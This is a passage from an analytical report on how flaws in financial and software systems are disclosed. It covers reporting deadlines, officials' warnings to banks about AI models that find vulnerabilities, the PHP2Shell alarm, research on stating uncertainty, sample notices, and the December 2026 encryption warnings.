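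| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Makers of software and devices tell national cyber teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, or a severe incident |
| Incident notification rule, US | Banks tell their federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred | Actual harm that disrupts the bank, or is reasonably likely to |
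| Form 8-K, Item 1.05, US | Listed companies tell the public | Four business days after judging an incident material | An unauthorised event that endangers the company's systems or data |

The bank in the earlier example has a three-year-old flaw and only one year of logs, which show no intrusion. Nothing in the table requires it to report the flaw, even though there is about a 3.5% chance that someone has used it. If the bank later finds an altered payment, it may have to report within hours. Because the duties depend on evidence, a bank with poor logs is less likely to face a deadline than a bank with good ones.

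DORA, which has applied since January 2025, lets firms voluntarily report significant threats. It also requires them to have plans for telling clients and the public about serious flaws where appropriate, and to tell clients who may be affected by a significant threat how to protect themselves. A bank could use these provisions for a flaw whose exploitation would leave no trace, but it has a good deal of discretion about when they apply.

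The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They cover a flaw only when there is "reliable evidence" that it has been exploited, which excludes almost any flaw whose exploitation leaves no trace. Makers may still report such flaws voluntarily. From December 2027 the act will also require makers to publish information about flaws they have repaired, though they can wait until users have had a chance to install the update. That would make it much harder for a commercial developer to leave a silent fix unexplained for years. Much non-commercial open software falls outside the act or has lighter duties, so the act may not change how volunteers maintain a blockchain.

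In the United States, the 36-hour rule requires a private report to a regulator, while the rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a public one. A company can postpone its public report if the attorney general decides that publication would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In May 2025 five banking trade groups petitioned the commission to withdraw the requirement, arguing that early publication interferes with investigations and can help criminals. Their argument is strongest for intrusions still under way. It doesn't apply to unexploited flaws, because the rule doesn't require anyone to report them.

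British regulators have a broader rule. A firm must tell them anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to be told. This leaves more to judgement than a 36-hour limit does, but a serious flaw can qualify without any sign of an attack.

Regulators' own systems can have flaws too. Late on 25 February 2026, a researcher told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, about a flaw in BankNet, a portal it uses to exchange information with banks. The OCC fixed the flaw the next day, and the researcher confirmed the fix worked. In its notice, the OCC reported that it had suspended the affected systems, that it had not identified unauthorised access to confidential bank information "at this time", and that its forensic work was continuing. Readers could tell that the search was unfinished, which a statement of "no evidence" alone would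 have hidden.

Banks want their supervisors to disclose breaches as quickly as banks must. In July 2026 American regulators promised to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours, twice the time that banks get. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, described the promise as unenforceable.

### Warning the banks about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to a limited group of organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. According to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity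 Risks* (2026), software makers had repaired less than 1% of the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos had found by then.

That same day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the meeting was meant to make sure the banks knew what such models could do and were preparing their defences. Nothing in the reports suggests that officials gave the chief executives a list of flaws in their banks' systems.

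Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks had warned the Treasury about threats to the Federal Reserve's payment systems and feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money.

The public learned of the meeting from journalists two days later. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. On Friday Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*). He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". Later that month Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a speech defending the meeting as extremely beneficial to protecting the banking system (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*).

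Here is how much others heard, and when:

| Date in 2026 | Officials told | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Five American bank chiefs | Nothing official; press reports on 9 April |
| 10 April | Canadian banks and financial firms | Confirmation that a meeting had taken place |
| 3 May | Television viewers | Bessent's advice to worry |
| 15 May | British financial firms | The full statement |
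| 7 July | Large banks in the euro area | The full letter and a separate public warning |

On 3 May a television interviewer asked Bessent whether Americans should worry about AI being used to hack their bank accounts. Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account* reports that he answered, "You should." PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* notes that he did not describe any measures that banks or the government had taken. He also did not suggest anything people could do about the threat.

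The British authorities published their advice in full. In a joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) dates to 15 May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms that the best models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and that firms should be able to repair more flaws, faster. They added that the statement set no new requirements.

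European officials went further. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, as ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) announced on 7 July. Its formal notice, ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), acknowledged that there was not yet a fully effective way to contain a lasting rise in the risk. It also said that if too many urgent repairs arrive at once, banks must either leave some flaws open or test the repairs less and risk outages.

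The same day, the European Central Bank (ECB) published Buch (2026), *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the heads of the large banks it supervises. The letter gave the banks until 31 October to submit plans for repairing flaws faster, and encouraged secure arrangements for sharing information about flaws. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on banks' technology from September to February 2027.

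These public warnings were unlikely to cause a run on a particular bank. They covered a capability that threatened all banks, so depositors had no reason to move their money from one to another. They also named no flaw that an attacker could use. An announcement that one bank's payment system had an unrepaired flaw would give its depositors a reason to leave and could help attackers, so the events of 2026 are little evidence of how depositors would react to such an announcement.

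### Who was left out, and what nobody wrote down

Much of the criticism concerned access. The chiefs of five very large banks heard the warning in person, while Bowman acknowledged that banks of all sizes were worried about getting the model. The Federal Reserve went without Mythos for at least three months after the meeting, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told senators in July that the central bank was still asking for the model and that it did not control who got access. The delay is hard to defend, because the Federal Reserve runs payment systems that other banks depend on.

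Foreign banks were also behind in getting access to the model. In May, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the ECB was preparing its defences without access, while Japan's three largest banks expected to start using the model within about two weeks. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that British banks had not yet arranged access, and that banks were too closely connected for each country to manage alone. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 150 further organisations in 15 countries.

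There is a case for giving the model to only a few organisations at first, because each additional one could misuse it or let it leak, and repairs to shared software eventually reach everyone. But banks also have their own software that no outside maker will repair, and unequal access leaves the weakest banks knowing the least about their own flaws. The ESRB warned that one weak institution could endanger the stability of the whole system.

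Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, objected in Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that the April meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. If one of the five banks later suffered a breach, shareholders could argue that its board had ignored a warning from the country's top financial officials, and neither side could prove what the officials had said. Shah also thought the warning might affect what the banks had to disclose to investors. He proposed a written summary for each bank's board, confidential but available if a dispute arose.

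Officials may reasonably fear that a written summary would leak or end up in court. But the meeting became public within two days, so leaving no record did not keep it secret. A summary of general risks would help attackers little, while one that listed particular flaws would need far tighter protection.

In a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 3 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the administration had called a meeting while weakening the supervision that might make banks act on it. Regulators had proposed that examiners could intervene over unsafe practices only if harm to a bank's finances was likely, not merely possible. She warned that a flaw someone had discovered but not yet exploited might not meet that standard. For example, a flaw with a 5% chance of ruining a bank would deserve urgent attention, but few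 people would call the harm likely. Under the proposal, cybersecurity weaknesses could count as unsafe practices, so much would depend on how examiners applied it.

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and government agencies find and confirm flaws in critical infrastructure and arrange repairs. The Treasury runs it with the homeland security and defence departments, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Two days later, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank which sent in its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. No deadline forces a bank to report an unexploited flaw, so that risk gives it a reason to repair the flaw without telling anyone, including other banks that run the same software.

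## Choosing the words

When the OCC told banks about the flaw in BankNet, it said separately that it had fixed the flaw and that it had not finished searching for intruders. Many notices combine the two. "We have resolved the issue" may mean that engineers fixed the software, that someone checked whether thieves had used the flaw, or both, and a depositor can't tell which.

### What a notice has to tell

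People with money in a system need answers to seven questions. The writer may be sure of one answer and have no idea of another, so each answer needs its own sentence.

| Question | A useful answer includes | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| How bad could it be? | The worst an attacker could do, and what the attacker would need | Someone finds an easier method |
| Is it fixed? | What the repair covers, its date, and who still has to install it | The repair turns out to be incomplete |
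| What did anyone search? | The records examined and the period they cover | More records turn up |
| What could the search have seen? | The kinds of use that would have left a mark, and the kinds that would not | Investigators understand the flaw better |
| How likely is past use? | A number, the reasons for it, and who is judging | New evidence, or a confession |
| What should holders do now? | One specific step, or a plain statement that there is none | An attack begins |
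| When will the next update come? | A date and an hour | Events that force an earlier one |

A notice needs a separate, dated claim about the repair. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, repaired two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server, which the press called PHP2Shell. The next day the scanning company Censys counted about 41 million PHP services on the internet still running affected versions and about one million with the repair (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Calling the flaws "fixed" that day would have been accurate for the software but not for most of the computers running it. A month later PHP's developers had to correct the repair, which *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) described as incomplete. If the repair has its own sentence in a notice,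 the developers can withdraw that sentence without casting doubt on the rest.

A notice can leave questions open and still be clear about what is missing and when readers will get it. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes a notice that PHP's team published the day before the release. The team gave the severity score of both flaws (9.2 out of 10) and the hour of the release, and advised readers to prepare for an upgrade. It withheld what the flaws were and which versions had them. It also said it would bring the release forward if the details became public or there was evidence of active exploitation.

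### Phrases that cover too much

Three phrases are common in notices about financial systems, and each can be accurate but leave most readers with a false belief.

| Phrase | The most a reader may take from it | The least the facts may support |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of exploitation" | Investigators searched thoroughly and would have found any theft | Nobody has looked, or use would leave nothing to find |
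| "Funds are safe" | Nobody has lost money, and everyone can withdraw in full | The writer knows of no theft, and the repair blocks new ones |
| "No immediate threat" | Nobody can use the flaw, so I need do nothing | The writer expects no widespread attack in the next few days |

Readers tend to take "no evidence" in its stronger sense, that the firm searched and found nothing, because they reasonably assume that a firm which had not searched would say so. With the 5% prior used earlier, the probability of past use is 0.26% if the firm searched and 5% if it did not.

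"Funds are safe" can mean that nobody has taken money, that the firm can pay everyone it owes, or that the asset will keep its price, and one of these can be true while another is false. ZODL's version of the phrase, in June 2026, could be challenged on the first two points. "No immediate threat" refers only to the near future. A bank could truthfully use the phrase about a weak cipher while a spy held a year of its recorded messages, waiting for the means to read them.

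Even "exploitation" needs a definition. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Greig that, during the PHP alarm, some companies used the word for targeted break-ins by skilled attackers, and others for crude attempts with code that did not work. The security company Sophos reported a successful exploitation and then retracted it, leaving a "small number of failed exploitation attempts". The executive director of the PHP Foundation said on the day of the release that it had seen no working exploits, while a researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built one in less than a day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Both could be right, since an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail against a live server.

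John Hultquist of Google chose his words better, stating both what his team had found and what might still be true. He wrote that his team had not validated any exploitation and had no evidence of successful wide-scale attacks, but that attackers might already have begun in a limited way.

Notices written for customers tend to be worse. *You ‘Might’ Be Affected* (Yixin Zou and colleagues, 2019) examined 161 letters that companies had sent about data breaches. The letters were long and hard to read, and many companies played down or obscured how likely the recipient was to be affected.

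### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers often fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text giving a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and some also saw a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

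| Average score out of 7 | Figure only | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the people behind it | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The sentence reduced trust in both the figure and its authors, while the range did not significantly reduce either. Across all four online experiments, with 4,249 people, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 of a standard deviation and the sentence by 0.55. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, and readers did not notice that the figure was uncertain. In the fourth experiment, about migration, people's views on the subject affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

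The team then tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, using COVID-19 statistics. A range may have lowered trust in the number slightly, but made no difference to trust in the source.

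These results favour numbers over vague words, but they are weaker evidence on whether to admit that a coin may be counterfeit. Participants could not lose money on the unemployment rate, and the researchers measured trust, not what people did next. The ranges also came from a known statistical method, whereas the chance that someone exploited a flaw without leaving a trace is a judgement. Van der Bles and colleagues call for more research on how people respond to doubt about the quality of the evidence, the kind a flaw notice has to convey.

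Readers also disagree about what words such as "unlikely" mean. The UN's climate panel publishes a definition for each such term it uses, with "very likely" meaning a probability above 90%. In a study of the panel's reports published in 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found that readers' interpretations differed from the official ones even when they had the definitions in front of them. A larger study in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

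Readers who interpret every probability word as closer to 50% will find "unlikely" more alarming than the writer meant. Suppose developers use it to mean a 2% chance that a $100 coin is worthless, but a holder takes it to mean 30%. The coin is worth $98 by the developers' estimate and $70 by the holder's. The developers chose a vague word to calm people, but it gives the holder more reason to sell than the number would have.

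### Warnings that don't come true

Overstating a flaw also has drawbacks. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and not salting before a frost cost much more. A computer sometimes advised salting when there was no need, and the researchers varied how often this happened. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that the study had 354 participants and that the effect of false alarms was significant but moderate. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no clear difference, but people who were told the probability of frost followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

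About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and field studies disagree about the effect of these false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But in a 2019 paper, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict who took shelter.

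Carnation, in Washington State, is an extreme case. Its sirens have gone off by mistake so often that when the mayor drives up to the evacuation site, "nobody's coming up", he told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

### The PHP alarm

The PHP2Shell disclosure was a warning of this kind to the whole internet. Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that OpenAI, which had helped to find the flaws, called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", and that the security company Wiz ranked them among the most severe in PHP and "arguably in software history". Both companies had reported ways of attacking PHP, so they knew the flaws best but also had some interest in their discovery seeming important.

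Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026) quotes the BBC's technology editor, who compared the flaws to an unexploded bomb and had never seen such a response to a cyber event that had not yet happened.

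Attackers made millions of attempts within a day, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had succeeded. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws were a little more complicated to exploit than expected, and that planners had expected attackers to move much faster. Most of the attack programs in circulation failed because servers normally shuffle the layout of their memory, which makes this kind of flaw harder to use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) had limited its claim to attacks "under the right conditions". That qualification should have had its own sentence, with an estimate of how common the conditions were.

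But the alarm had some basis. The company VulnCheck found a way around the memory protection within days. By 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Large-scale attacks had still not occurred, according to the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the security world had faced an emergency or overreacted.

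The warning was right about the worst case and right to advise updating at once, but the speed of attack it implied was wrong, and the advice to shut down a site depended on that speed. Suppose closing a shop's website for six hours costs $60,000 and a break-in would cost $5 million. Closing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 1.2%. For a bank with the same closing cost and a potential loss of $500 million, the threshold is 0.012%. A warning that gave the worst case and the difficulty of attack separately would have let the shop and the bank reach different decisions.

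OpenAI also claimed that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon later reported attempts to exploit them dating from 17 October, four days before the repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). These attempts show that some attackers knew of the flaws during the embargo, but OpenAI's claim could still be true because researchers had reported the flaws on 11 August. The journalist Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thought that those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The words "to our knowledge" were honest, but a company knows little about attackers who keep their discoveries secret.

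Whittaker admitted he had expected mass hacks. He said they did not come because the large web hosts had received the fix before the public did and because the flaws were hard to exploit. We can't tell from the evidence how much each factor contributed.

### What doesn't carry over from weather

Unlike a tornado, attackers respond to a warning. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Depositors also respond, and may start a run.

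A warning about a flaw can also look like a false alarm because it worked. If enough operators install the repair, the attack may never come, and the people who expected it will think the warning was wrong. Tornado warnings differ in this respect, because heeding a siren can't prevent the tornado.

The largest difference is in what people learn afterwards. By morning everyone knows whether the road froze, and after thousands of nights a forecaster can check whether frost followed 30% of the forecasts that gave it a 30% chance. But nobody may ever find out whether someone exploited a flaw whose use leaves no trace, so holders can't learn from experience which developers to believe, and developers can't learn whether their 5% was a good estimate.

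The weather experiments support giving a probability and a recommended step together, so that people can see why a warning was reasonable even if nothing happens. A central bank can't use them to estimate how many depositors would leave after reading such a warning.

### When officials leave a gap

Not issuing a notice also has effects. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

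People wanted explanations, but for some days officials had few to offer. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that foreign bots used the delay to spread conspiracy theories already circulating on social media. Better-informed people speculated too. On 29 November, Jeremie Harris, the head of the AI security company Gladstone AI, suggested in an interview that hurried repairs might explain the trouble at the aviation agency and JPMorgan. According to EconoTimes' *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Discovery as Attack Attribution Remains Difficult* (2026), he also thought it unlikely that groups of AI agents had played a part, but impossible to know. Outsiders can't know without the companies' logs, though the companies themselves may be able to.

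Harris added that a government might be reluctant to admit a real attack by another state. If people believe this, an official denial does little to reassure them. A denial is like a search that finds nothing, where the chance of detection is the chance that officials would have admitted an attack. If someone starts with a 2% suspicion of an attack, a denial lowers it to about 0.1% if officials would admit 95% of real attacks, but only to 1.8% if they would admit 10%.

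Officials therefore need to give people a way to check what they say. On the first day, when they know almost nothing, they can still say which systems failed, which causes engineers have ruled out and by what test, which causes they are still examining, and at what hour they will give the next update. A punctual update, even an unhelpful one, leaves less room for rumour than a good explanation a week later. The OCC's "at this time" indicated that its statement was provisional, but it gave no date for an update.

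### One notice, four ways

Consider an invented payment firm, Pellbrook, which holds money for shopkeepers. On Monday 2 March an engineer finds that anyone with a Pellbrook account could have read other customers' names, balances and payments. The firm repairs the flaw the next day and publishes this:

> We recently found and fixed a potential security issue. We have no evidence that anyone exploited it. Your funds are safe and there is no immediate threat to customers.

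Every sentence may be true, but Pellbrook could publish the same words whether it had searched every record, searched none, or had no records to search, so customers can't tell which is the case.

A better notice begins with what the firm knows in all three situations:

> From 1 June last year until 3 March, a flaw meant that anyone with a Pellbrook account could have read other customers' names, balances and payments. We repaired it at 6 pm on 3 March, and you do not need to install anything. Nobody could have used it to move money. On 4 March we compared every customer's balance with our bank's records, and they matched.

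If Pellbrook has searched and found nothing, it can continue:

> We searched for signs that anyone had used the flaw and found none. Our servers recorded every lookup from 1 June onwards. To test our search, we hid 40 fake intrusions in a copy of those records and found 38. Before the search, our security staff thought there was about a 5% chance that someone had used the flaw. They now put it well below 1%. You do not need to do anything. We will publish an outside auditor's review of the search on 20 March.

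If nobody has searched yet:

> We do not yet know whether anyone used the flaw. Our servers recorded every lookup, but nobody has examined the records. An outside firm starts today. Until it reports, treat any caller who quotes your past payments as a possible fraudster. By noon on Friday 13 March, we will publish what it has found, even if it has not finished.

If nobody can ever find out:

> We cannot find out whether anyone used the flaw, because our servers kept no record of lookups before 3 March. Our security staff think there is about a 5% chance that someone did, because the flaw was hard to notice and we have seen no such data for sale. They built the system, and others may judge the chance differently. We suggest assuming that a stranger may know your payment history and treating any caller who quotes it as a possible fraudster. We will write again on 3 April, or sooner if stolen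 data appears, but we may never know whether the flaw was used.

The planted intrusions let the firm replace "a thorough search" with a figure that customers can weigh, although 40 is a small sample and a careful thief may not behave like a fake one. The two versions that leave the question open give the same precaution, because a customer who might be exposed should act in the same way whether the doubt will last a week or forever. But the middle version gives customers a reason to wait until Friday, while those who read the last version have to decide now, and the firm would be wrong to suggest to them that better information is coming.

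None of the versions explains where the error was. Customers don't need that detail to protect themselves, and it might help an attacker find a similar error.

Developers disclosing a flaw in a coin's shielded pool could not reuse the sentence about matching balances. They would have to write that they could not confirm that every coin in the pool was genuine, and that the last owners to withdraw would bear any shortfall.

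### Does plain uncertainty cause selling?

Publishing "We cannot find out" is hard when customers can move their money by phone. The argument against saying so is that most people who read "no evidence" keep their holdings, while some who read "nobody can know" will sell and hurt people who would otherwise have lost nothing. The two Zcash announcements of June 2026 fit this account, though the franker one also contained new facts.

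The usual reply is that false reassurance costs more once somebody corrects it. That is only sometimes true. Suppose that a frank notice would lower a coin's price by 20%. A soothing one would lower it by 2%, but if the truth came out later the total fall would be 35%, because holders would also stop believing the developers' other statements. If c is the chance of a correction, the expected fall after the soothing notice is:

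2(1 − c) + 35c = 2 + 33c

This is less than 20% if c is below about 55%. Developers who care only about the price and think the truth will probably stay hidden would gain on average by reassuring people.

Some false claims are more likely to be corrected than others. Developers of open software can't understate a flaw's severity for long, as Bitcoin's developers found in 2018. The PHP team lost control of its schedule when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online two days before the planned release. A false claim about severity is therefore almost certain to be corrected, so making one is unwise even for a selfish developer. But no record can contradict a false claim that nobody used an untraceable flaw. In that case the argument from self-interest fails, and the case for frankness has to rest on what developers owe the people who buy or stay because of what they read.

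Developers who will have to write more notices have another reason to be frank. Once holders suspect that a team would publish "no evidence" regardless of the facts, its honest notices lose their effect too, including one that reports a thorough search that found nothing. Sabin describes the same danger with exaggerated warnings, after which fewer people may believe a later warning that is accurate.

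No study has yet given real holders different notices about the same flaw and recorded what they did. An exchange or payment firm could run one with an invented flaw and volunteers who stood to lose small sums, randomly assigning each a version of the notice like Pellbrook's. For now, the claim that plain uncertainty causes runs rests on a few cases in which the wording, the facts and the state of the market all differed.

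## The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but did not say which cryptography was affected. Within a day cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value, and two days later they lost about as much again. Few people knew which systems were at risk, and nobody had told the public whether anyone might already have exploited the weaknesses.

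### From rumour to joint statement

The confusion began in late November, before officials spoke, when a rumour spread online that an AI laboratory had cracked the encryption behind online banking. Elon Musk helped spread it. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research on a different subject. Its AI had found weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main standards of post-quantum cryptography, which are newer encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, and outside cryptographers agreed.

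Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said in an interview on Tuesday for *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) that nothing AI laboratories had announced so far would compromise modern encryption. He said any result that did would need careful review, and its finders would have to share it with "critical parties" before publishing it.

On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat", according to the copy in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances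 did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the call to move faster. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Neither text mentioned Anthropic's paper of two days earlier, so readers had to guess whether it was the subject. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to the paper, while *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that the connection was unclear. Wrongly linking them could have done harm, because Anthropic's paper was about the new standards that officials were asking everyone to adopt. An engineer who thought the warning was about lattice cryptography would have had a reason to delay the move.

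In a series of posts on X on Wednesday night, Prince confirmed that Cloudflare had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". When someone asked what was at risk, he told people to assume the worst about two broad families of cryptography. Another person asked whether one particular standard had been broken, and he answered, "There are things worse than that," a reply he later deleted. By about 2 am in New York he was writing that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time, as Torpey (2026) recounts in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*.

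On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was separate from Anthropic's paper. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The British prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

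Late that day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian cryptographic standards, said in a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old ones. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had made the discoveries. By Saturday, according to the news site Bloomingbit, the newspaper had also reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

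The two companies confirmed their role on Saturday 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. Also on Saturday, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised the companies' cooperation. Sunday's reports by Sabin and by Constantin (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*) mentioned no later official statement.

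### Four ways of describing the threat

The official descriptions do not contradict one another, but each denies something slightly different.

| Source | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice, 2 December | "a significant threat" | How soon, and how much of it depends on quantum computers |
| Joint agency statement, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | A narrow threat now, or a wide one later |
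| British agency, 3 December | "no immediate threat" | Any threat that needs more time |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Threats to governments and other special targets |

The joint agency statement is the weakest reassurance because it rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still be true if a few well-equipped spies could read some messages today, or if anyone could read everything starting in 2028. Whitehouse's version rules out the first case, although most readers would take the two to mean the same thing.

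The press and the public got both versions of the American message on the same afternoon. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, complained that people were reading too much into the advisories, which described a strategic priority, not an emergency. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that the cryptographers he spoke to were taking them "deadly seriously", in the sense that the deadlines for changing systems had abruptly moved. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. All of these statements could be true, but a small business owner reading them would still not know whether to act this week or next year.

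### What happened to bitcoin

| Date | Bitcoin price | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November | $59,166 | Rumours were spreading |
| 1 December | $61,243 | Anthropic had published its lattice paper |
| 2 December, evening | About $59,300 | The official warnings, then Prince's first posts |
| 3 December, morning | About $50,900 | A night of speculation |
| 3 December, later | $54,265 | A partial recovery |
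| 5 December, 13:01 UTC | $41,445 | A second sell-off |

The figures come from Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026), Torpey, The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Crypto Market Loses More Than $200 Billion as Bitcoin Falls 20%* (2026).

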